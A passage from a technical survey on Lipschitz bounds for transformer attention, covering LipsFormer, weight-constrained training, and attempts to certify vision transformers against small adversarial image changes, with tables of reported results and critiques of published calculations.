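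The bound of 194,000 is so large mainly because ε is small. Normalisation takes a query of 0.001 to 0.71 and a query of −0.001 to −0.71, so a change of 0.002 becomes a change of 1.41. Where the queries, keys and values have length 1 before normalisation, the local Lipschitz constant is at most about 194. A larger ε lowers the global bound but also shrinks the scores of short vectors. With ε = 0, the normalised query is discontinuous at zero, so there is no global bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that the official LipsFormer code sets ε to 0.

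Qi and colleagues note that Swin Transformer V2, an earlier image classifier, is not Lipschitz because it uses cosine scores but does not normalise the values. Bounded scores limit how fast the weights change, but the output's rate of change also scales with the length of the values, which is unbounded. Query-key normalisation has the same problem. Normalising the values as well solves it, but a head can then pass on only the direction of a value and not its length.

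### From one layer to the whole of LipsFormer

To bound the whole network, Qi and colleagues also had to replace LayerNorm, which is extremely steep for tokens with little spread. Their CenterNorm subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation:

CN(x) = γ ⊙ (D/(D − 1)) (x − μ) + β.

CenterNorm is a linear map plus a shift, with Lipschitz constant D/(D − 1) when γ is 1, where D is the token width. Qi and colleagues treat this constant as 1, but their smallest CSwin-based network applies CenterNorm 50 times at widths from 64 to 512, and the constants multiply to about 1.26. CenterNorm also doesn't keep tokens at a fixed size, which is part of LayerNorm's purpose.

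The skip connections need attention too. If f has constant 1, then x + f(x) can have constant 2, and 50 such blocks can have constant 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. LipsFormer uses x + αf(x) with a small learned α for each coordinate. Let M be the number of blocks, κ the largest constant of any f, and α = 1/M. By the product rule, the constant of the network is at most

(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ exp(κ),

since 1 + u is never more than exp(u). For κ = 1 this is at most 2.72 at any depth.

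The theorem is a good reason to shrink α as networks get deeper. As a numerical guarantee, it is only as good as κ, and κ has to cover the attention blocks. With κ = 194,000, exp(κ) has more than 84,000 digits. (The product on the left is far smaller in this case, about 10¹⁷⁹ for 50 blocks, but no more useful.)

These bounds describe the network at the start of training. Qi and colleagues scale each fully connected and convolutional weight matrix to spectral norm 1 at initialisation and then let it change freely. They say one could easily constrain α and γ throughout training, but they did not do so. In the run they plot, the average size of α first grew and then levelled off.

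They trained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and did not use warmup, the usual slow rise of the learning rate at the start of training. The tiny version built on Swin reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for Swin itself, and the tiny version built on CSwin reached 83.5%, compared with 82.7% for CSwin. The base versions improved by 0.5 and 0.4 points, respectively.

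It is hard to credit the Lipschitz parts with these gains, because LipsFormer also adds convolutions to every block. In shorter, 100-epoch runs, the tiny CSwin version scored 81.6% with the convolutions and 80.7% without them. That 0.9-point difference is larger than the gain over CSwin.

Other comparisons from the same set of runs bear on the Lipschitz parts directly:

| Change to the network | Accuracy after 100 epochs |
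|---|---|
| None | 81.6% |
| L2 attention instead of cosine attention | 81.3% |
| Dot-product attention | Diverged |
| LayerNorm instead of CenterNorm | Did not converge |
| No normalisation | 80.3% |
| Ordinary (Xavier) initialisation | 81.6% |
| Five epochs of warmup | 81.2% |
| α = 0.4 instead of 0.2 | Diverged |

Dot-product attention failed here in a network without LayerNorm or warmup, which usually keep it stable, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary transformers. The 0.3-point gap between cosine and L2 attention is small, and differences of this size appear throughout the table. Setting the spectral norms to 1 at initialisation did not affect accuracy.

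### Constraining the weights during training

Newhouse and colleagues constrain the weights after every training step, so the bound still holds after training. Their attention layer divides dot products by the query width d rather than √d. They measure the size of a vector by its root mean square (RMS), which is 1 for a vector of ones at any width. The size of a sequence is the size of its largest token.

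With queries q, keys k and values v, their theorem gives the attention step a Lipschitz constant of at most

max( 1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖) ),

where the change in the input is the sum of the changes in q, k and v. If all three have size at most 1, attention is 1-Lipschitz, a result that they credit to Large and colleagues (2024).

The proof uses the fact that a dot product divided by d is at most the product of the two vectors' RMS sizes. The scores therefore change by at most ‖k‖‖Δq‖ + ‖q‖‖Δk‖. Multiplying by ‖v‖ and adding ‖Δv‖ gives the theorem. The layer also divides its output by 3, because changing the tokens changes the queries, keys and values together.

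(For a scale s in place of 1/d, the same argument puts a factor sd in front of ‖v‖ max(‖q‖, ‖k‖). Newhouse and colleagues print √(sd), which is right for changes in the rescaled queries and keys but too small for changes in the original ones when sd is above 1.)

Restricting queries and keys to unit length gives a Lipschitz guarantee but greatly limits how sharply a head can focus. Every score lies between −1 and 1, so no attention weight can be more than e², or about 7.4, times another. With 1,024 tokens, a head can give any one token at most 0.7% of its attention. Longer queries and keys allow sharper attention but raise the Lipschitz bound.

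Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods for keeping weight norms below a chosen cap. Spectral normalisation divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value. Their own spectral soft cap applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to all the singular values at once, which shrinks mainly the large ones. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes.

The optimiser also matters. Muon, a recent optimiser, makes updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η, so Newhouse and colleagues can calculate how strong the soft cap must be to cancel the largest possible growth. Even ordinary weight decay gives a strict limit under Muon. If each step multiplies the weight matrix by 1 − λη and then adds at most η to its norm, a norm that starts below 1/λ stays there. The common optimiser AdamW does not limit its updates in this way. In sweeps over some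 1,600 small image classifiers and 800 small transformers, weight decay and spectral normalisation gave lower loss at a given bound with Muon than with AdamW.

The skip connections take a weighted average of the two branches, (1 − 1/L)x + f(x)/L, where L is the number of skip connections. If f is 1-Lipschitz, so is the result, whereas the formula in LipsFormer allows growth up to a factor of 2.72. The model has no LayerNorm, and its embeddings (the vectors that represent input words) have RMS size at most 1.

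Newhouse and colleagues trained 145-million-parameter models of this kind on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
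| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |

Constraining the model to a Lipschitz bound of 10 reduces its accuracy by almost half. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, and four times as much training text (2.8 billion tokens instead of 0.7 billion). With equal training, the best constrained model is about three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

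The caps are approximate. Spectral normalisation used two iterations to estimate each norm, and the true norms were about 10% above the cap. The LipsFormer figure is also doubtful, because Newhouse and colleagues set N in its formula to 128, the width of a head, when N should be the number of tokens.

With every matrix at its cap of 16, their recipe gives about 10²⁷⁴, which is close enough to 10²⁶⁴ to show why the bound is so large. An attention layer's constant grows with the square of the size of its input, and the bound must hold for the largest input that the earlier layers could produce. That limit grows 47-fold with each pair of attention and fully connected layers. It exceeds 10¹⁸ before the last of the twelve attention layers, while the largest activation that Newhouse and colleagues found in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

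The bound is extremely loose, as they acknowledge, and knowing the activations better would not fix this. With an activation size of 160 at every attention layer instead of the worst case, the same method still gives about 10¹⁰⁶. The remaining looseness comes from multiplying each layer's worst case by the next layer's.

Small bounds seem compatible with good performance in a small, shallow model. On a million characters of Shakespeare, a transformer with three blocks and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline with six blocks. Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be well tuned, and the two models used different optimisers.

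They tested adversarial attacks only on fully connected image classifiers. Two networks both had about 45% accuracy on clean images, but their Lipschitz bounds were 15.2 and 7,619. Under attack, the accuracy of the network with the lower bound fell more slowly. This fits the theory, although the optimisers differed here too.

### Attention as a step of gradient descent

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* keeps the steepness of dot-product attention and makes it harmless by subtracting a small multiple of the output. For a token x and a context x₁, …, x_N, the layer computes

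Γ(x) = x − η Σ_j P_j A x_j, with P_j proportional to exp(xᵀA x_j).

The sum is the gradient of the logarithm of the average of exp(xᵀA x_j), which is a convex function of x. The layer is therefore one gradient descent step of size η on that function. This requires the value matrix to equal A, the product of the query and key matrices, but the query and key matrices can differ from each other.

Differentiating once more gives the Jacobian

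I − η · Cov(Ax₁, …, Ax_N),

where the covariance uses the attention weights. In the proof that dot-product attention is not Lipschitz, the same covariance made the Jacobian grow without limit. Here it has a minus sign and a factor η. If no Ax_j is longer than B, the eigenvalues of the covariance lie between 0 and B². A step size of at most 2/B² then keeps the eigenvalues of the Jacobian between −1 and 1, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz in x.

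If A = 1 and the context is 10 and −10, then B = 10 and η can be at most 0.02. With η = 0.02, moving x from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to −0.0099, almost as far. If the context changes to 20 and −20 while η stays at 0.02, the slope at 0 becomes −7. This is why the theory needs a compact domain. Each layer's step size depends on its range of inputs, which the same work describes as difficult to estimate precisely.

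The constant of 1 also covers only changes in x with the context held fixed, but in self-attention the context changes too. For A = aI and tokens of length at most R, the inequality from the start of this section gives a total constant of at most 3 + 2/(aR²), with δ as the measure of change. *Approximation Theory* instead measures a change of context by the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance the tokens move, and proves only that some finite constant exists. That constant can be very large because one token in a very long context can receive half the attention, yet moving it adds little to the average distance. With scores of up to 10 in size and the largest permitted η, the constant is at least about 49 million.

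Each layer moves a token by at most ηB, which is no more than 2/B, or 0.2 in the example with tokens at 10 and −10. Ordinary attention could move the token all the way to 10. A network of these limited layers may therefore need to be very deep to compute anything complicated.

The main theorem shows that, with enough layers, networks restricted in this way can approximate any scalar-valued function on a compact domain that is 1-Lipschitz in x and C-Lipschitz in the context. For any ε > 0, some network of these attention layers and similar fully connected layers stays within ε of the target function at every input and satisfies the same two Lipschitz conditions. The accuracy does not depend on the number of tokens.

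For any two inputs, the proof constructs a small network that takes the required values at both. It then combines such networks by taking maxima and minima, which never raise a Lipschitz constant, until the result is close to the target everywhere. Taking the maximum of two networks requires running them side by side. One attention layer generally can't replace two, because the softmax would mix their scores, so the proof uses two layers in sequence.

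The theorem does not show how to train such a network. It puts no limit on the norms of the linear maps at the start and end of the network, and only selects networks that happen to satisfy the Lipschitz conditions as a whole. It also gives no estimate of the depth required. It is restricted to networks that output a single number, because vectors have no natural maximum or minimum.

A related design may avoid the limit on step size. *Approximation Theory* cites an anonymous 2026 submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, which starts from a similar gradient flow but uses proximal maps. A proximal step evaluates the gradient at its end point rather than its starting point. For a convex function with second-derivative matrix H, the step's Jacobian is (I + ηH)⁻¹, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 for every step size η. However, computing the layer's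 output requires solving an equation.

### Comparison with L2 attention

Whether a bound grows with N depends partly on the norm. When δ measures the change, limiting the range of the scores removes N from the bound, because the scores of distant tokens can't keep falling as the number of those tokens grows. L2 attention doesn't limit how low scores can fall, so its constant grows with log N.

| Method | Is the bound global? | Does it grow with N? | Must weights be tied? |
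|---|---|---|---|
| L2 attention (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | As log N, with a further √N in the 2-norm bound | Queries and keys share a matrix, and values pass through A |
| Scores divided by R² (simplest version) | Yes | Not in δ; at most as √N in the 2-norm | No |
| Cosine attention (Qi and colleagues) | Yes, if ε is above 0 | As N² in the printed bound; not in δ, and at most as √N in the 2-norm, with a tighter proof | No |
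| Capped weight norms (Newhouse and colleagues) | For every text, because embeddings have limited size, but not for arbitrary vectors | Not in the largest RMS change of any token | No |
| Gradient step (*Approximation Theory*) | No, only on a compact domain | Not in x or in δ | Values use the product of the query and key matrices |

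## Can a Lipschitz bound certify a transformer against adversarial inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier gives its chosen class a lead of 10.2 over the runner-up on one small photograph. Changing the photograph by a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 eliminates that lead.

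Defences that researchers test only against known attacks have often failed against better ones. A Lipschitz bound can instead prove robustness with a single run of the model. Such proofs now cover a fair share of images for convolutional networks, though only against tiny changes. For transformers with attention, they cover few or no images, and the published calculations have gaps.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

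A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Let F(x) be the vector of scores for input x, L the Lipschitz constant of F in the 2-norm, and M the margin between the highest and second-highest scores.

If the input moves by δ, the vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. The lead of the winning class y over another class j is F_y − F_j. This is the dot product of F with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. That vector has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The prediction cannot change as long as this is less than M, which gives the certified radius

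r = M / (√2 · L).

With a margin of 3 and L = 1, no change shorter than 2.1 can alter the answer. With L = 10, the radius is 0.21. (In the ∞-norm the √2 becomes 2, because the winner can fall by the full L‖δ‖ while its rival rises by as much.)

The radius depends only on the ratio of M to L, so multiplying all the scores by ten, which multiplies both M and L by ten, doesn't change it. The loss functions used to train networks for certification therefore penalise any margin below √2 · L · ε, where ε is the target radius.

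The certificate proves that the model's prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. A model that confidently misclassifies a panda as a badger can have a large certified radius around that image. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the radius is at least ε.

The usual ε for small photographs is 36/255, or 0.141, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of this length could alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by about two-thirds of a step each.

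### Twelve blocks of L2 attention

Take a stack of 12 blocks of the form x + f(x), where f is an L2 attention layer with one head of width 64, 197 tokens and unit weight norms. The bound for f is 24 in the 2-norm, or 23.76 before rounding, so each block has a constant of at most 24.76. Counting attention alone, the product rule gives

24.76¹² ≈ 5 × 10¹⁶.

A margin of 3 then certifies a radius of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. This certificate is valid but useless, because two different 8-bit images are at least 1/255 apart, so the only image inside the radius is the original. The radius is also smaller than the gap between neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

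Part of that very large product reflects real sensitivity. Suppose all the weight matrices are the identity and the tokens differ along only one coordinate, with the first token at 0, 98 tokens at 2.83 and 98 at −2.83. The 12 blocks then amplify a very small move of the first token by a factor of about 68, so the true Lipschitz constant of the stack is at least about 68. With a margin of 3, no certificate based on a global constant could guarantee a radius above 0.03.

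Much of the gap between 68 and 5 × 10¹⁶ is probably looseness in the bound. Some of it comes from the single-layer bound of 24, whereas the steepest slope found earlier for this layer was 0.81. If 0.81 were the layer's true constant, each block would have a constant of 1.81 and the product over all blocks would be about 1,200.

The drop from 1,200 to 68 shows how much multiplying worst cases loosens the bound. A block is steepest when the two groups are at one particular distance from the first token. Each block also moves the groups about 12% further away, so they pass through that distance only once, but the product rule counts the steepest slope 12 times.

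Trained networks give even larger products. In *CertViT*, Gupta and Verma (2023) calculated the product for several small vision transformers with L2 attention. It was 1.4 × 10¹³ for a 6-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 1.6 × 10²⁸ for a 12-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images. Neither network had any certified images.

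Convolutional networks built for certification avoid this growth by using orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. Each layer then contributes a factor of 1, so the product stays at 1 however deep the network is.

Attention has no obvious equivalent of a length-preserving layer. For fixed attention weights, a layer multiplies the tokens by a matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows sum to 1. Such a matrix preserves all lengths only if it is a permutation, in which each output token copies a different input token. A layer that averages tokens shrinks some differences, and if later layers depend on those differences, the network has to stretch them again.

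### Converting pretrained vision transformers

Gupta and Verma wanted to certify existing transformers, because training a large one from scratch under a Lipschitz constraint takes a lot of compute. They replaced dot-product attention with L2 attention and trained the new layers with the rest of the network frozen. Then they lowered the Lipschitz bound by alternating two steps. One step moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount. The other corrects the weights so that each layer still roughly reproduces its original outputs on the training data. A final round of ordinary training recovers some of the lost accuracy.

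The same method was also applied to convolutional networks, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The radius is 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the other datasets, which include CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified | Bound on L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 98.2% | 82.9% | 61.3% | 0.8 |
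| MNIST | Transformer | 97.8% | 64.2% | 54.5% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 81.2% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformer | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | 42.4% | 35.2% | 25.4% | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Transformer | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% | 12.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Convolutional | 38.1% | 34.9% | 26.3% | 6.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Transformer | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% | 13.2 |

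A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy that any method could certify. On CIFAR-10, this limit is 42.7% for the transformer, well below the convolutional network's certified accuracy of 69.1%. A tighter bound could raise the transformer's certified accuracy by at most 10 points. Most of the gap therefore exists because the transformer is less robust, not because its bound is loose. The same is true on Tiny ImageNet, where the transformer's limit is 13.1%.

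On the full ImageNet, 12 of the 14 pretrained transformers that Gupta and Verma converted certify no images. The other two are among the smallest, ViT-T/16 with 21.7% of images certified and DeiT-T with 17.3%. ViT-B/16 keeps 59.3% accuracy under attack, but because its Lipschitz bound is 1,720, an image needs a margin of 343 to be certified at 36/255. ViT-T/16 has a bound of 10.9, so a margin of 2.2 is enough. The loose bound could account for the whole gap between ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy of zero, although a failed attack does not prove that an image is safe.

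### Do the converted networks have a global bound?

L2 attention has a global bound only if queries and keys share a matrix, and with several heads the values must also pass through the factor A. Gupta and Verma state the condition on queries and keys, and their parameter counts are consistent with it. Converting ViT-T/16 reduces its size from 5.7 to 5.2 million parameters, and dropping one 192 × 192 matrix from each of its 12 layers would remove about 0.44 million. They give no formula for the attention layer, so it is unclear whether the values pass through A.

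LayerNorm is a bigger problem. Gupta and Verma explain how they bound the patch embedding, the attention layers and the fully connected layers, but they give no bound for LayerNorm and do not mention removing it. For the Swin models, they write that everything except the attention stays the same. A single LayerNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1 can magnify a change 316 times, far more than the 10.9 they report for the whole of ViT-T/16.

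An omitted LayerNorm would also explain why ViT-T/16 lost less than five points of clean accuracy when its calculated bound fell from 2 × 10²⁷ to 10.9. The network has 24 skip connections, so by the product rule the average bound of a branch must have dropped from about 13 to about 0.10. One would expect a network with such tightly limited branches to lose most of its accuracy.

Shrinking the token vectors that enter a LayerNorm by a factor of ten hardly changes its output. Dividing the patch embedding and the output of every branch by ten therefore leaves the network's predictions almost the same. The product of the weight norms falls steeply, but the network is no harder to fool. A drop in a Lipschitz constant calculated without LayerNorm is therefore not enough to show a real gain in robustness.

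The certificate also has two smaller problems. Gupta and Verma estimate spectral norms by power iteration, which can make L too small and the certified radius too large. For GELU, the activation function in the fully connected layers, they use a Lipschitz constant of 1.12 read off a graph, but the exact value is 1.129.

Small errors of this kind can matter. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and others checked the reference code of GloRo, a method for certifying convolutional networks, and found flaws an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share of the test images had adversarial examples within that radius.

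The published calculation therefore does not prove the transformers' certified percentages, which are best read as what the method would certify if the missing factors were harmless.

### Replacing attention with shifts

Two later image classifiers keep much of the layout of a vision transformer but drop attention. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, drop it partly because the bound for L2 attention depends on the input size, which makes a tight constant hard to obtain. Their network, LipShiFT, mixes information between positions by moving some of the features at each position to neighbouring ones. A shift rearranges numbers without changing them, so it has Lipschitz constant 1 and no weights to control.

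They also replaced normalisation with LipsFormer's CenterNorm and GELU with an activation function whose Lipschitz constant is 1, and trained for large margins. The resulting networks still have Lipschitz bounds between 27 and 427, but their margins are large enough to compensate. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, LipShiFT certifies 63.2% of CIFAR-10, 34.1% of CIFAR-100 and 28.1% of Tiny ImageNet.

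Menon and colleagues' certificates also rely on an unjustified correction for dropout. They train with dropout and multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by 1 minus the dropout rate when computing certificates. But in PyTorch, which they used, dropout does nothing at test time, so the full bound applies to the deployed network. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the correction would double every certified radius without changing the network. When they varied the rate from 0.1 to 0.6, certified accuracy was highest at 0.6, where clean accuracy was lowest, and they attribute this to the correction. The main results may be only slightly too high, but they don't prove robustness.

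(Their comparison with CertViT also contains a slip. They list its CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet models at ten times their actual size, and conclude that LipShiFT wins on Tiny ImageNet with about half the parameters. It has 49 million and the CertViT model has 9 million, so LipShiFT is about five times as large.)

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take the same idea further in *LipNeXt*, a network with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, at least in exact arithmetic. They begin with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel at a time and wrap around at the image border. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

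A LipNeXt block multiplies the features at each position by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a small fraction of them by one position in each direction, and multiplies by the transpose of R. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation function that replaces some entries with their absolute values. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. Because R is learned, training determines which combinations of features each block shifts.

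Keeping the matrices orthogonal used to take the most computation in training. Hu and colleagues update each matrix by multiplying it by a very nearly orthogonal one, then replace it with the closest exactly orthogonal matrix after every pass over the data. This requires little enough computation to train networks with one to two billion parameters. However, they train in a 16-bit number format, and Brau and colleagues warn that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

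The next table compares the certified robust accuracy of these networks at 36/255 with that of BRONet, a 2025 convolutional network that is among the strongest. All the networks were trained without artificially generated images.

| Network | How positions exchange information | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | L2 attention | 33.1% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 21.7% (best of 14) |
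| LipShiFT | Shifts | 63.2% | 34.1% | 28.1% | Not reported |
| BRONet | Convolutions | 70.6% | 40.2% | 29.0% | 37.6% |
| LipNeXt | Shifts | 73.2% | 44.1% | 35.0% | 41.2% |

LipNeXt has the highest score in every column, but it is also much larger, with 2 billion parameters on ImageNet against 86 million for BRONet. At similar sizes on CIFAR-10, the two score almost the same, with 71.2% and 70.6%. Training on generated images also raises scores. With them, BRONet reaches 40.7% on ImageNet, half a point behind LipNeXt, and LipNeXt reaches 81.7% on CIFAR-10.

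These are the best deterministic guarantees available, but they cover only very small changes. In a 224 × 224 colour image, a change of 36/255 spread evenly over all the values alters each by less than a tenth of a brightness step. At a radius of 1, or about two-thirds of a step per value, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of ImageNet, but this requires a separately trained network whose clean accuracy is 41.0% instead of 57.0%.

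### Has any transformer matched the convolutional networks?

In October 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, "no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to the convolutional models". They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

CertViT's result on MNIST comes closest to a counterexample. Its transformer certifies 54.5% of images at a radius of 1.58. In the same table, at the same radius and with comparable accuracy, GloRo certifies 50.1% with a convolutional network, and Local-Lip, a similar method, certifies 55.8%.

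This result is limited evidence because MNIST is the easiest of these datasets and the bound for LayerNorm is missing here too. Gupta and Verma may also have obtained lower scores from the rival methods than others did. On CIFAR-10, with the same type of convolutional network, they report 49.3% for GloRo and 54.1% for Local-Lip, whereas Menon and colleagues list 60.0% and 60.7%.

ViT-T/16 certifies 21.7% of ImageNet, which is within a factor of two of BRONet's result at the same radius. However, its reported Lipschitz constant is the hardest to reconcile with the network's architecture. LipShiFT and LipNeXt come much closer to the convolutional networks or overtake them, but they have no attention. They show that the overall layout of a transformer is compatible with certification, but not whether attention is.

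The judgement therefore seems right for certificates based on a Lipschitz bound on an attention-based network. It is too broad if meant to cover every kind of certificate, because some methods do not need such a bound.

### Certificates without a global bound on the network

Randomized smoothing makes any classifier certifiable, including one built on dot-product attention. It adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that a noisy copy yields the most common class and the second most common. The vote cannot change within a radius of

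(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.64.

Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. After the transformation Ψ⁻¹, the probability of each class has Lipschitz constant 1/σ with respect to the input, however steep the original classifier is. The noise provides this bound even though the architecture has none. The method requires many runs for every input, and its guarantee holds only with high probability because p_A and p_B must be estimated from samples. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a related noise-based approach with transformers as the base model.

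Relaxation-based verification bounds the network's output over a small region around one input, without changing the network. The calculation uses the input's attention weights, so an input far from any tie in the scores can get a good certificate even if the layer is extremely steep elsewhere. Most such verifiers replace each non-linear operation with simpler upper and lower bounds and pass these through the network one operation at a time.

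*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) shows why this is loose for attention. The verifier assumes the worst case for each operation and adds these up, even though there may be no single input that produces them all. The product rule has the same weakness, but with products instead of sums. As a result, Ataei notes, you can't tell from a weak certificate whether the model is fragile or the method is loose.

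His own method bounds the scores, attention weights and values in a single optimisation problem. Its error shrinks with the square of the region's radius, while the output's range shrinks only in proportion to the radius. On every attention head of GPT-2 small, its bounds were tighter than those from CROWN, typically by a factor of four to twenty. CROWN is a standard verifier that bounds one operation at a time.

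These certificates cover only single heads under changes to the normalised tokens, not a whole model. Some of the difficulty of certification is fundamental. Ataei proves that finding the exact worst case for one head is NP-hard when the query can vary and each token lies in a box, even with two tokens. The hardness comes from the product of a query and a key, not from softmax. That product also makes dot-product attention non-Lipschitz.

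### What a small radius means for text

For images, every point within the certified radius is at least approximately an image. In a language model, however, each token's embedding comes from a finite list of vectors, and an attacker can only replace one vector on the list with another. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other vector on the list, the certificate doesn't cover any replacement of that token.

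LayerNorm gives an embedding of 768 numbers a length of 27.7, so two perpendicular embeddings are 39 apart. Even if the whole network had a Lipschitz constant of 1, certifying it against a swap of one for the other would require a margin of 55 between the top two scores. With softmax, the chosen answer would have to be about 10²⁴ times as likely as the runner-up. Two closely related words whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.9 are 12.4 apart, and certifying that swap would still require a margin of 17.5.

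Scaling down the embeddings doesn't help. If they are all ten times shorter, swapping one token for another changes the input by a tenth as much, but the next layer needs a Lipschitz constant ten times larger to compute the same output.

A certificate also covers every vector within such a radius, and most of that coverage is wasted because almost none of those vectors represents a word. Insertions and deletions are another difficulty because they change the number of tokens, and Euclidean distance is not defined between inputs of different lengths.

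Another approach is to measure distance in edits from the start. Brau and colleagues describe work by Abad Rocamora and others that uses an extension of the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. They bound each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance, so a single run of the model can certify robustness to a number of edits. Because edits come in whole numbers, the certificate is useful only if its radius is at least 1.

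The other way is to take advantage of the finite list. For a single head, Ataei shows that one can compute the exact worst case over any listed substitutions. Suppose the query is fixed, s_j is the score of the token at position j, and h_j is its value in the direction of interest. The output in that direction is

Σ_j exp(s_j) h_j / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The softmax-weighted average of the h_j, with scores s_j, exceeds a number r exactly when Σ_j exp(s_j)(h_j − r) is positive. Each term depends on only one position, so we can choose the most damaging substitute for each position separately. The worst case is the r at which the largest possible sum is zero. If the query token can change too, we repeat the calculation for each of its substitutes.

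With 20 positions and 10 candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ possible texts, but each trial value of r requires only 200 terms. This works because the head's input at each position is one of 10 known vectors. From the second layer on, each token's vector depends on all the substitutions before it, so the possible vectors at each position no longer form a short list.

Even a certificate that covered every one-word edit would include edits that should change the model's answer, such as inserting a "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence. Images do not have this problem at these radii, because a change of two-thirds of a brightness step never turns a cat into a dog. A certificate for text therefore has to specify which edits preserve the meaning, which neither a norm nor an edit distance does.

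## Do Lipschitz-controlled transformers withstand attacks better in tests?

In published tests, transformers trained to be less sensitive to input changes usually keep more of their accuracy under weak attacks than ordinary transformers. Under strong attacks, the advantage mostly shrinks to one or two percentage points. L2 attention has mostly done worse than dot-product attention, though the two may not have been trained the same way in those tests.

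Attack tests prove much less than a certificate, since a model can resist every known attack and still have no certified radius. A low Lipschitz bound doesn't guarantee robustness either, because the margins may also be small.

### The attacks

FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every pixel value by the full permitted amount (the budget) in the direction that raises the loss. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes several smaller steps and pulls the image back within the budget after each one. AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with Square, which uses random search.

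A budget of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. In a 32 × 32 colour image, the total change can reach a Euclidean length of 0.43, about three times the usual certification radius of 36/255.

These bounds don't cover prompts that change a language model's behaviour. Luo and colleagues define the Lipschitz constant using the norm of the difference between inputs, and a reworded prompt need not be a small change in any norm.

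### Penalising large weights

One way to make attention less steep is to keep its weights small. *SpecFormer* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) adds a penalty to the training loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared spectral norms of W^Q, W^K and W^V over all heads and layers. It estimates the norms with one round of power iteration per training step.

They derive the penalty from a local bound, which for changes close to the input X comes to

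N(N + 1) ‖X‖² ( ‖W^V‖ ‖W^Q‖ ‖W^K‖ + ‖W^V‖ ),

where ‖X‖ is the Euclidean length of all the tokens together. For 197 normalised tokens of dimension 768 and unit weight norms, this is about 12 billion, while the bound of Castin and colleagues gives about 4,700 for a head of width 64. The formula therefore shows which weights to shrink, but says little about how robust the result will be. (As printed, it also fails for tokens very close to zero. There it tends to zero, although attention still passes on the average of the tokens.)

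Training can also offset the penalty's effect by scaling up other parameters. If it halves W^Q and W^K but doubles LayerNorm's γ, the attention scores stay the same. Likewise, a larger W^O can compensate for a smaller W^V.

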